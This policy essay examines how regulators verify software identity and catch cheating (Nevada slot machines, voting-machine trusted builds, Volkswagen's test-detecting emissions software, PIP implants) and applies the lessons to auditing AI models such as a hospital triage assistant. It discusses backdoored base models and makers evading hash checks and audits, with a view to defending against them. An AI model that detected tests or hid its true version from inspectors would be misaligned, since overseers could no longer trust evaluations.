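Gambling regulators have a simpler task. In Nevada, a manufacturer needs the state's approval before casinos can offer a new slot machine, and again before it changes the software. Inspectors can visit a casino, open a machine, compute a hash of its program with their own equipment and compare it with the hash of the approved version. A mismatch is good evidence of a violation, because the casino has no right to alter the program.

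The inspectors also need supervision. In the 1990s, Ronald Harris, a programmer at Nevada's gambling regulator, rigged slot machines to pay out when a player inserted coins in a certain sequence. He reportedly did so by tampering with the equipment his colleagues used to check the machines.

American voting machines go through a "trusted build". Under the federal certification programme, which is voluntary although many states rely on it, an accredited laboratory reviews the manufacturer's source code, compiles it on a clean, isolated computer, and records the hashes of the resulting files. Those files become the certified version, and election officials can check the software on their own machines against it.

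HCSEC's British inspectors long failed to recreate a file that Huawei had already made. The American laboratory avoids this problem by making the official file itself, so it does not matter whether the manufacturer's build would have matched.

In 2022, the US cybersecurity agency CISA warned of a flaw in a Dominion touchscreen voting machine. The machine displayed a hash of its own software, so malicious software could have displayed the expected hash, though CISA had no evidence that anybody had exploited this in an election. Inspectors should therefore use separate equipment to read the files on a voting machine, or on a server that reports the hash of its own AI model.

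Control over who can touch the machines also matters. In 2021, Colorado barred Mesa County from using its voting machines after an unauthorised person attended a software update there. The state could no longer be confident that nobody had tampered with them, and replacing them was safer than relying on another hash check.

These checks depend on four conditions, which AI products meet only in part:

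| Condition | Slot machine | Triage assistant on a hospital's server | Triage API | Published base model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the maker may alter the software | Yes | If the contract says so | Yes | No |
| An authority or its laboratory has the approved copy | Yes | Not required | Not required | No approved copy exists |
| Inspectors can reach the installed files | Yes | Yes | Not without the maker's help | Only where they know of a copy |
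| The maker must report each software change | Yes | No, but it must document changes | No, but it must document changes | Usually not |

The installed triage assistant most resembles a slot machine. An authority could meet the missing conditions by requiring the maker to deposit the assistant's weights and report each new version, and by forbidding hospitals to alter the weights.

### Declarations about connected cars

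The US Commerce Department's connected-vehicle rule, issued in January 2025, restricts software based on who supplies it. Carmakers may not import or sell cars whose connectivity or automated-driving software comes from a supplier owned by, controlled by or subject to the jurisdiction of China or Russia. The software ban begins with the 2027 model year, and a ban on connectivity hardware follows with the 2030 model year.

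The department relies mainly on paperwork. Carmakers and importers submit declarations of conformity, in which they certify that they have complied, and keep supporting records for ten years. The department first proposed requiring bills of materials too, but dropped this from the final rule. A carmaker must therefore investigate its suppliers, but the rule does not provide for routinely comparing the declaration with the code in the car. A supplier that hides where it got its software could deceive an honest carmaker, just as the triage maker could deceive an honest importer.

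In June 2026, the department refused under the rule to authorise sales by Polestar, an electric car brand controlled by the Chinese group Geely, even though it builds the Polestar 3 in South Carolina (Popa, 2026, *Trump administration bars Polestar from selling new EVs in the US*). The refusal applies from the 2027 model year, and existing owners keep access to the service network (Brown, 2026, *Polestar Barred from U.S. Market Under Connected Vehicle Rule*). Ownership is much easier to verify than the authorship of code, so the rule is easiest to enforce against companies like Polestar.

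The US connected-car rule also affects American companies. AsiaOne's *US connected-car rule prompts Ford, other automakers to seek licenses* (2026) reports that Ford asked for permission to keep importing the Lincoln Nautilus, which it builds in China. Bea (2026), in *This government rule is the reason several foreign-made EVs are banned*, still described Ford as an applicant on December 1. Yu (2026), in *US connected-car crackdown widens from Chinese tech to ownership ties*, reports that proposed legislation would add limits on Chinese ownership that could affect carmakers based outside China.

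Two of the rule's exceptions would work poorly for AI models. Chinese software from before March 17, 2026 is exempt if no Chinese or Russian supplier maintains or alters it after that date. A similar exception for models would let an American firm keep using old DeepSeek weights, along with any backdoor in them. The rule also generally exempts open-source software if its human-readable source code is fully available, but people can't read open weights the way they can read source code, even when the weights are available.

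### Keeping track of updates

Car software changes after the sale, often over the internet. UN Regulation 156, which the EU and many other markets apply, lets authorities keep track of these changes. The manufacturer assigns a number to the software relevant to each safety or environmental approval. The steering number, for instance, covers all the software that affects whether the car meets the steering rules. An inspector can read the number through a standard port in the car.

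If the manufacturer changes that software in a way that affects the approval, it must get the approval extended or replaced and assign a new number. An update to the music player needs neither. The manufacturer also keeps a register of the software versions behind each number, with data such as hashes for checking that the files are intact. Altered software could still display the old number, but an authority can check the files themselves against the register.

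The AI Act's documentation could easily include such a register. Deciding which changes matter is harder. A car has separate programs for steering and music, but a language model uses the same weights for many tasks. If the triage maker fine-tunes its assistant to write clearer summaries, the assistant may also rank patients differently. The safest rule would be to treat every change to the weights as relevant to the approval, at least until the maker has repeated the main tests.

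### Approved software that cheated

None of these identity checks would have caught Volkswagen's emissions cheating. From 2009, the company sold diesel cars in the United States with software that detected official emissions tests. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), the software used the position of the steering wheel, the speed, the air pressure and how long the engine had been running, among other information. It turned the emission controls fully on during a test and weakened them on the road, where the cars produced up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. About 11 million cars worldwide had such software.

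Volkswagen's cars contained the software that the company had submitted for approval, so a hash check would have found a match. American law required carmakers to disclose any software that weakened emission controls in normal driving, but Volkswagen did not disclose such software in its applications.

Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the difference by putting measuring equipment in cars and driving them on ordinary roads. Two Volkswagens exceeded the limit by 5 to 35 times, while a BMW mostly met it. Regulators investigated, and Volkswagen admitted the deception in September 2015, after the EPA threatened not to approve its 2016 models. From 2017, the EU required road tests as well as laboratory tests for new types of car.

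Contag and colleagues (2017) later found the mechanism in the software itself. They extracted the code from engine computers and worked out how it compared a car's progress with the speed pattern of the official test. They then wrote a program that searched about 900 versions of engine software and found a possible cheat in more than 400. An inspector could run the equivalent of the road test on an AI model by giving it ordinary hospital cases, but would find it much harder to search the model for a cheat.

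### Where the comparison with models fails

A programmer can often work out what a line of Huawei's code does by reading it, which is how the inspectors found default passwords and memory-handling mistakes. A model's weights can't be read this way. The nearest equivalent of source code is the training data, training program and settings, but reading all of it would not tell an inspector how the finished model behaves. HCSEC wanted to confirm that Huawei's binaries matched the source code so that it could rely on what it had read. Even an exact repeat of a model's training would not give an inspector anything as informative as that source code.

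Some parts of an AI product are ordinary software, including the program that runs the model and the code that prepares its input. An authority can read and compile these as HCSEC did, and it should, because a backdoor in them could alter the answers of an otherwise sound model.

Recompiling a program usually takes minutes or hours, and programmers can make the result identical to the original. Retraining a large model takes far more time and computing power, and seldom produces exactly the same weights.

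AI models can also change faster than the software covered by earlier checks. The NCSC wanted HCSEC to evaluate each relevant product at least every two years. A company that runs an AI model on its own servers can replace it several times in that period without sending anything to its customers. Even if an authority could evaluate a model in a month, it might finish after the maker had retired that version.

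It is normal to alter a model. A casino that changes a slot machine's program is probably cheating, but a hospital that fine-tunes an open-weight model on its own records may be using it exactly as the developer intended. If 200 hospitals did this, they would produce 200 sets of weights, none of which would match the original hash. An authority could forbid changes to the triage assistant because it is a finished product with a narrow purpose. Forbidding changes to its base model would defeat much of the reason for publishing the weights.

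Finally, regulators usually know where the machines are. Britain could send its orders to 35 operators, and Colorado could bar a single county's machines. Nobody has a list of everyone who holds a copy of a popular open-weight model, so a state can't collect the copies.

### Lessons that still apply

The trusted build would work well for the last steps in making an AI product. An accredited laboratory could take the triage maker's 16-bit weights, quantize them with its own tools and make the resulting file the approved version. Because the laboratory would not need to recreate the maker's file, missing settings, which have made published conversions hard to repeat, would not be a problem. The laboratory could also do the fine-tuning itself, which would show what data went into that step.

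The laboratory's version would differ slightly from the maker's, so the maker would have to repeat its tests on the new file. The laboratory would need secure access to patient records, and its involvement would make it harder to decide who is responsible if the assistant harms someone. The process also would not remove a backdoor from the base model. But for a product that helps decide which patients a doctor sees first, the extra work seems reasonable.

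Authorities should also require a single version where they can. If the triage maker sells the same weights to every hospital, one evaluation covers them all. If it adapts the assistant for each customer, the authority faces the problem HCSEC had with the 5G base stations and should at least require a hash for each version and a test of the differences.

Britain's experience also suggests setting conditions before a product becomes hard to replace. The government had managed the risks of Huawei's equipment since about 2003 but did not demand proper control of its source code and build tools until 2010. By then, operators depended on the equipment, and refusing updates until Huawei complied could have left known flaws in their networks. A hospital buying its first triage assistant can more easily insist on deposited weights, a register of changes and full conversion records, because it can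 still choose another supplier.

The Volkswagen case is a reason to let outsiders test products too. University researchers found the problem in cars that regulators had approved years earlier. Authorities could prohibit contracts that stop hospitals from testing an AI product or publishing the results. This would cost very little and make it harder for a maker to know who is testing.

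## What do import checks on medical devices teach?

Device regulators check an importer's papers against their own records, and they can hold a product back on suspicion alone. Both practices would suit AI models, but most of the physical checks that go with them would not, because they depend on a shipment, a sample or a factory.

### Into the United States

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates a product as a medical device if its maker intends it for diagnosing or treating disease, so the triage assistant would probably count as one. To ship the assistant to American hospitals installed on a small server, the maker would first have to register its premises with the FDA and list the product. It would have to renew the registration every year. The assistant would probably also need marketing clearance. For most moderate-risk devices, this means a 510(k) submission, which argues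 that the device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale. The riskiest devices need full approval, based on evidence that they are safe and effective. A European certificate would not replace these steps, because the FDA does not recognise other countries' authorisations.

When the server reaches the border, the importer files an electronic declaration. A regulation reproduced by FindLaw requires it to include the maker's registration number and the product's listing number, and FDA says it must also include a code for the intended use. According to FDA's *Importing Medical Devices*, the agency compares these details with its databases and treats compliance as verified if they match. Otherwise, it may ask for more information or detain the product. A screening program called PREDICT makes the first comparison, so a low-risk shipment with accurate data can pass without anyone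 looking at it.

This is a stronger check than the AI Act requires of importers, because the authority holds the record used for comparison. A maker that forges a clearance letter still can't add a clearance to the agency's database. However, a match doesn't verify the files on the server.

The agency therefore examines some shipments and takes samples. To test medical gloves, for example, an analyst fills each sample with a litre of water and looks for leaks. The law lets the agency refuse a product that merely "appears" to break the rules, whether the evidence comes from a sample or something else. The importer can argue its case, but must export or destroy the goods if it loses.

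### Import alerts

Once FDA has found a violation, an import alert lets it detain future shipments of the product without examining them, according to the agency's *Import Alerts*. The importer then has to show that each shipment is free of the violation, or the agency will refuse it. FDA says some alerts cover certain products from a whole country or area.

FDA's *Import Alert 99-49* (2026) covers medical devices that don't meet US identification rules. American law requires most devices to carry a unique device identifier (UDI), a code that shows the maker, the model and usually the batch, serial number or version. The maker must also enter the device in a public database. The alert's "red list" names five firms, four in China and one in South Korea, whose products lacked the code, the database entry or both. The products include examination gloves, a powered wheelchair and surgical sutures.

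A listed firm can get a single shipment released by providing evidence such as a corrected label. To leave the list, it has to convince the agency that future shipments will comply too. A missing identifier is a violation in itself, so nobody has to show that the gloves leak or that the wheelchair is dangerous.

### How often do inspectors visit foreign factories?

The agency also inspects factories abroad, though it doesn't visit most foreign establishments in any given year. The table uses fiscal 2025 figures from FDA's *Annual Report on Inspections of Establishments*, which combines drugs and devices.

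| Location | Registered establishments | Inspections | Inspections per 100 establishments |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 6,553 | 218 | 3.3 |
| European Union | 4,830 | 227 | 4.7 |
| India | 1,417 | 217 | 15.3 |
| United Kingdom | 793 | 51 | 6.4 |
| Other foreign countries | 7,073 | 279 | 3.9 |
| United States | 22,223 | 2,740 | 12.3 |

There were 992 foreign inspections, about one for every 21 foreign establishments. Of those establishments, 15,850 were registered for devices. The table leaves out some kinds of visit, including inspections of makers of the lowest-risk devices. The agency concentrates on riskier sites, so a maker of heart valves should expect more frequent inspections than a maker of toothbrushes.

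Other governments' inspections fill only part of the gap. The agency recognised 393 of them that year under its mutual recognition agreements, but those agreements do not cover devices. For devices, it accepts audits from a separate programme it runs with Australia, Brazil, Canada and Japan in place of its own routine inspections.

### Into the European Union

The checks that EU importers of medical devices must make are much like those in the AI Act. Article 13 of the EU's 2017 Medical Device Regulation requires the importer to verify that the device has a CE marking, a declaration of conformity, a label and instructions, and that the maker has appointed a representative in the Union. The importer must also check that the maker has assigned a unique device identifier (UDI), where one is required, and has registered the device in Eudamed, the EU's device database. If an authority asks for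 samples, the importer must provide them free of charge.

The regulation's drafters planned to announce by March 2020 that Eudamed was fully working, but its first parts became compulsory to use only in May 2026. A similar database for AI models would be simpler in some ways, but I would not count on it being ready on time.

For all but the lowest-risk devices, a notified body must also assess the maker before the maker can sell them. Notified bodies are independent certifiers, often private companies, designated by a national authority. Software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment generally needs this assessment, so the triage maker could not certify itself, though it could for most high-risk uses under the AI Act. The maker chooses and pays the notified body, which gives the certifier a reason to keep the maker happy. To limit this, the regulation bars notified bodies from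 advising the makers they assess and from linking their assessors' pay to the results. An assessor who used to work for a maker must wait three years before assessing it.

### The PIP implants

The best-known failure of this system involved Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French maker of silicone breast implants. PIP's certified documents listed a gel from the American supplier NuSil, but from October 2002 the company filled many of its implants with an unapproved industrial silicone. DW's *PIP breast implants* (2021) reports that the scandal affected about 300,000 women in as many as 65 countries, and that a British report found the implants ruptured twice as often as others.

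PIP's notified body was the German company TÜV Rheinland. Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Prothèses PIP* counts 13 checks on PIP's premises between October 1997 and January 2010, none of which found a breach. PIP's staff knew when the auditors were coming and hid the unapproved gel. French health inspectors discovered the fraud in March 2010.

The auditors could have found the substitution years earlier in PIP's own records. PIP deleted its purchases of the unapproved gel from its database, but it did not add fake purchases of the approved gel, which came from NuSil. In 2004, PIP made about 20,000 implants without buying any NuSil gel. The auditors had checked the purchasing department that November. In *Pourvoi n° 21-14.843* (2023), the Cour de cassation, France's highest civil court, upheld a finding that this mismatch should have prompted an unannounced visit. Asking NuSil how much gel it had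 delivered would also have confirmed the substitution.

TÜV replied that the comparison was harder than it sounds, because PIP bought many materials for several kinds of implant and might have been using up old stock. That would excuse missing a year of slightly low purchases, but not a year with none. TÜV also argued that PIP's reported rupture rate stayed near the average for silicone implants until late 2009. If so, performance data showed no sign of a problem for about seven years, while the purchasing records would have shown one within about two.

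### What the courts decided

The courts first considered whether a certifier had to look for fraud at all. German lower courts had held that TÜV needed to inspect only PIP's quality system, not the materials it used, according to Noerr's *PIP silicone breast implants*. The Court of Justice of the European Union took a middle position in *Judgment in Case C-219/15 Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH* (2017). Under the directive then in force, a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced visits, test devices or read business records. But if it had evidence that a device might not comply, it had to take all the steps necessary to meet its obligations.

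The court left compensation to national law. In Germany, the Bundesgerichtshof's *Urteil VII ZR 151/18* (2020) ruled out a claim based on TÜV's contract with PIP. According to MedTech Europe's *Judgement of the German Federal Court on the liability Notified Bodies* (2020), the judges accepted that a notified body could still be liable to patients on other grounds.

The French ruling of 2023 confirmed that TÜV was at fault but overturned the damages, which judges in Lyon then had to reconsider. The lower court had held TÜV responsible for implants certified from April 2001, although the fraud began in late 2002 and the auditors should have noticed it in November 2004. A second ruling on the same day, the Cour de cassation's *Pourvoi n° 22-11.541* (2023), criticised auditors at TÜV's French subsidiary for playing down problems they had found and growing steadily closer to PIP. It also allowed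 claims by women outside the EU, because they too had reason to trust the CE marking. Bandon-Tourret and Clarac (2025) report in *Product Liability and Safety 2025* that French courts again held in 2024 that the certifier could be liable.

### Stricter audits, and plans to relax them

Annex IX of the Medical Device Regulation requires checks that the old directive did not. A notified body must visit the maker unannounced at least once every five years, in addition to its yearly assessments, and must test samples from the production line or the market. For the highest-risk devices, it must also test essential materials and, where appropriate, check that the quantities bought match the quantities in the finished products. An auditor who made that last check at PIP in 2004 would have noticed the missing gel.

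The system has contributed to shortages of some devices, and the European Commission now wants to loosen parts of it. Under its December 2025 proposal, notified bodies could replace some on-site audits with remote ones and would review the technical file for certain devices only when concerns arise, according to Arthur Cox's *MDR IVDR overview of the Commission's December 2025 proposed amendments*. Certificates, which now last at most five years, would generally have no expiry date, according to the UK government's *COM 2025 1023 EU MDR EU IVDR Explanatory Memorandum*.

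The Council of the European Union's *Regulation to simplify rules on medical and in vitro diagnostic devices* (2026) reports that most governments welcome the proposal overall, although several worry about the combined effect of the changes. The European Parliament hopes to vote on its position in early 2027. Remote audits may be fine for reviewing procedures, but I think they would be a mistake for a maker like PIP, because the auditor sees only what somebody points the camera at.

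### When the software changes

Medical device regulators have had to decide which software updates need a new review, and the AI Act's authorities will face the same question constantly. In the EU, a unique device identifier (UDI) has two parts. The device identifier identifies the device model, and the production identifier shows the batch, serial number or software version. A maker needs a new device identifier if an update changes the software's original performance, safety, intended use or interpretation of data. For a minor update, such as a security patch, the maker changes only the production identifier.

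In the United States, a maker generally needs a new 510(k) if it changes a device in a way that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, or if it makes a major change to the intended use. The maker decides whether a change meets this test and records its reasons. The table applies both sets of rules to the triage assistant.

| Change | New EU device identifier? | New US clearance? |
|---|---|---|
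| Security patch to the server program | No | Usually not |
| Clearer menus that do not affect safety | Usually not | Usually not |
| Fine-tuning on another year of records | Probably | Probably, unless an agreed plan covers it |
| A different base model | Yes | Almost certainly |
| Use for children as well as adults | Yes | Almost certainly |

American law lets a maker get some changes authorised in advance through a predetermined change control plan, which describes the expected changes, how the maker will test them and what risks they could create. If the agency authorises the plan along with the device, the maker can make those changes without a new submission. The triage maker's plan might allow yearly fine-tuning on records from the same hospitals, as long as the new version still recognises at least 95 percent of the heart attacks in a fixed set of test cases. Switching to a cheaper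 base model would fall outside the plan. The Commission's proposal would introduce similar plans in Europe, agreed between makers and notified bodies, according to Solicitors Journal's *EU moves to reset medical devices regulation*.

These plans help an honest maker update its model quickly, but they do less to stop a dishonest one, because the maker runs the tests and decides whether an update fits the plan. An authority could ask for the hash and test results of every version released under a plan, so that it could at least repeat the tests later.

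For devices that can connect to the internet, American law also requires the application to include a software bill of materials covering commercial, open-source and off-the-shelf components. The agency can use this list to find which devices contain a program with a newly discovered flaw. But the statute doesn't mention model weights, so the maker of the triage assistant might list the program that runs it and leave out the base model.

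### Where the comparison breaks down

If hospitals download the triage assistant or use it through the API, the maker still needs clearance to sell it, but there is no shipment for PREDICT to screen or for officials to detain. This is a serious gap because the American system relies on border checks to catch sellers who skip the earlier steps.

A chemist can identify the gel in a breast implant from a small sample, without help from the manufacturer, PIP. In much the same way, comparing a model's weights with those of known models can identify the base model it was built from, but not the patient records used to fine-tune it. Customers who can only use the model through an API can't make this comparison because they don't have its weights.

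An inspection visit also reveals less about an AI model than about a medical device. PIP, the French breast implant maker, needed drums of unapproved gel, which took up space and had to be moved before each audit. A server looks the same whatever model it runs, and a maker can switch models after inspectors arrive but before they reach the server, so they would also need logs from before their arrival.

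Updates can also come out faster than the FDA can review them. The agency aims to decide on a 510(k) within 90 days of its own review time. A maker that updates its API every week would release 12 versions in that time. It could reduce the problem by updating less often, which seems a reasonable tradeoff for a hospital product.

The largest gap is that device law doesn't reach the developer of a general-purpose base model. Device law depends on a product's intended use, which is why the American import declaration requires an intended-use code. The base model's developer can truthfully say that it had no particular medical use in mind, so the law applies only to the triage maker who gave the model a medical use. That maker may have downloaded the model for free and never spoken to its developer. The developer of an open-weight model often doesn't know who is using it, whereas NuSil could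 have told an auditor how much gel it had sold to PIP.

### What authorities could copy

Registration would be the easiest part to copy. The AI Act already requires providers to register most high-risk systems in an EU database, but it doesn't require them to supply a hash. If it did, an importer's or hospital's software could hash the delivered files and look up the result automatically, much as PREDICT looks up a listing number. Unlike the American check, this would test the product as well as the paperwork. It would work for the installed triage assistant but not for the API.

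The identifier needs a similar improvement, because a UDI depends on the maker's labelling just as a version number does. The database should link each identifier to one hash, and every change to the weights should get a new production identifier, even if the change is too small to need a new review. The API could return the identifier with each answer for the hospital to store. A dishonest maker could return a false identifier, but it would be making a specific false statement for every patient, which is easier to prosecute than a vague model card.

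An alert for AI models could work without a border if it bound the people an authority can reach. Once a maker was on the list, importers could not sell its new versions, and hospitals could not install them, until the maker had shown that they complied. American alerts need little evidence, which is dangerous if the evidence is a lineage test. With the 5 percent error rate assumed earlier, more than half of the products flagged for hiding a foreign base model would belong to honest makers. A missing or mismatched hash is a much safer reason for an alert, like the missing identifier in Alert 99-49. A maker can quickly correct an honest mistake, and nobody has to prove where the model came from first.

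Authorities would also need to watch for listed makers that return under another name. They could search the register for the old hashes, which would catch a maker that had not altered the files.

Unannounced audits are worth copying in two forms. Inspectors can test a remote service through an ordinary customer's account, which is cheap enough to do every month instead of every five years. When they visit the maker's premises, the PIP case suggests they should ask for invoices as well as files. Suppose the installed assistant can process 5 million tokens for each hour that one GPU runs. If the API handles 10 billion tokens a month, the maker should be paying for about 2,000 GPU-hours. If the cloud company's invoice shows only 300, inspectors would have good reason to investigate further.

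A gap of 20 percent would mean little, since a busy service can use its GPUs more efficiently than a single hospital does. The maker could rent extra GPUs and leave them idle to raise its bill to the expected level, but it would lose most of the money it saved by running a cheaper model. The check is harder if the maker owns its machines, although the electricity bill might help. As with the gel, the figures should come directly from the supplier.

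Regulators should also share their refusals. American officials refused to authorise PIP's silicone implants in May 2000, but TÜV says nobody told it about that decision. If one country's authority finds that a model's documents are false, it should tell the others the same day and give them the model's hash.
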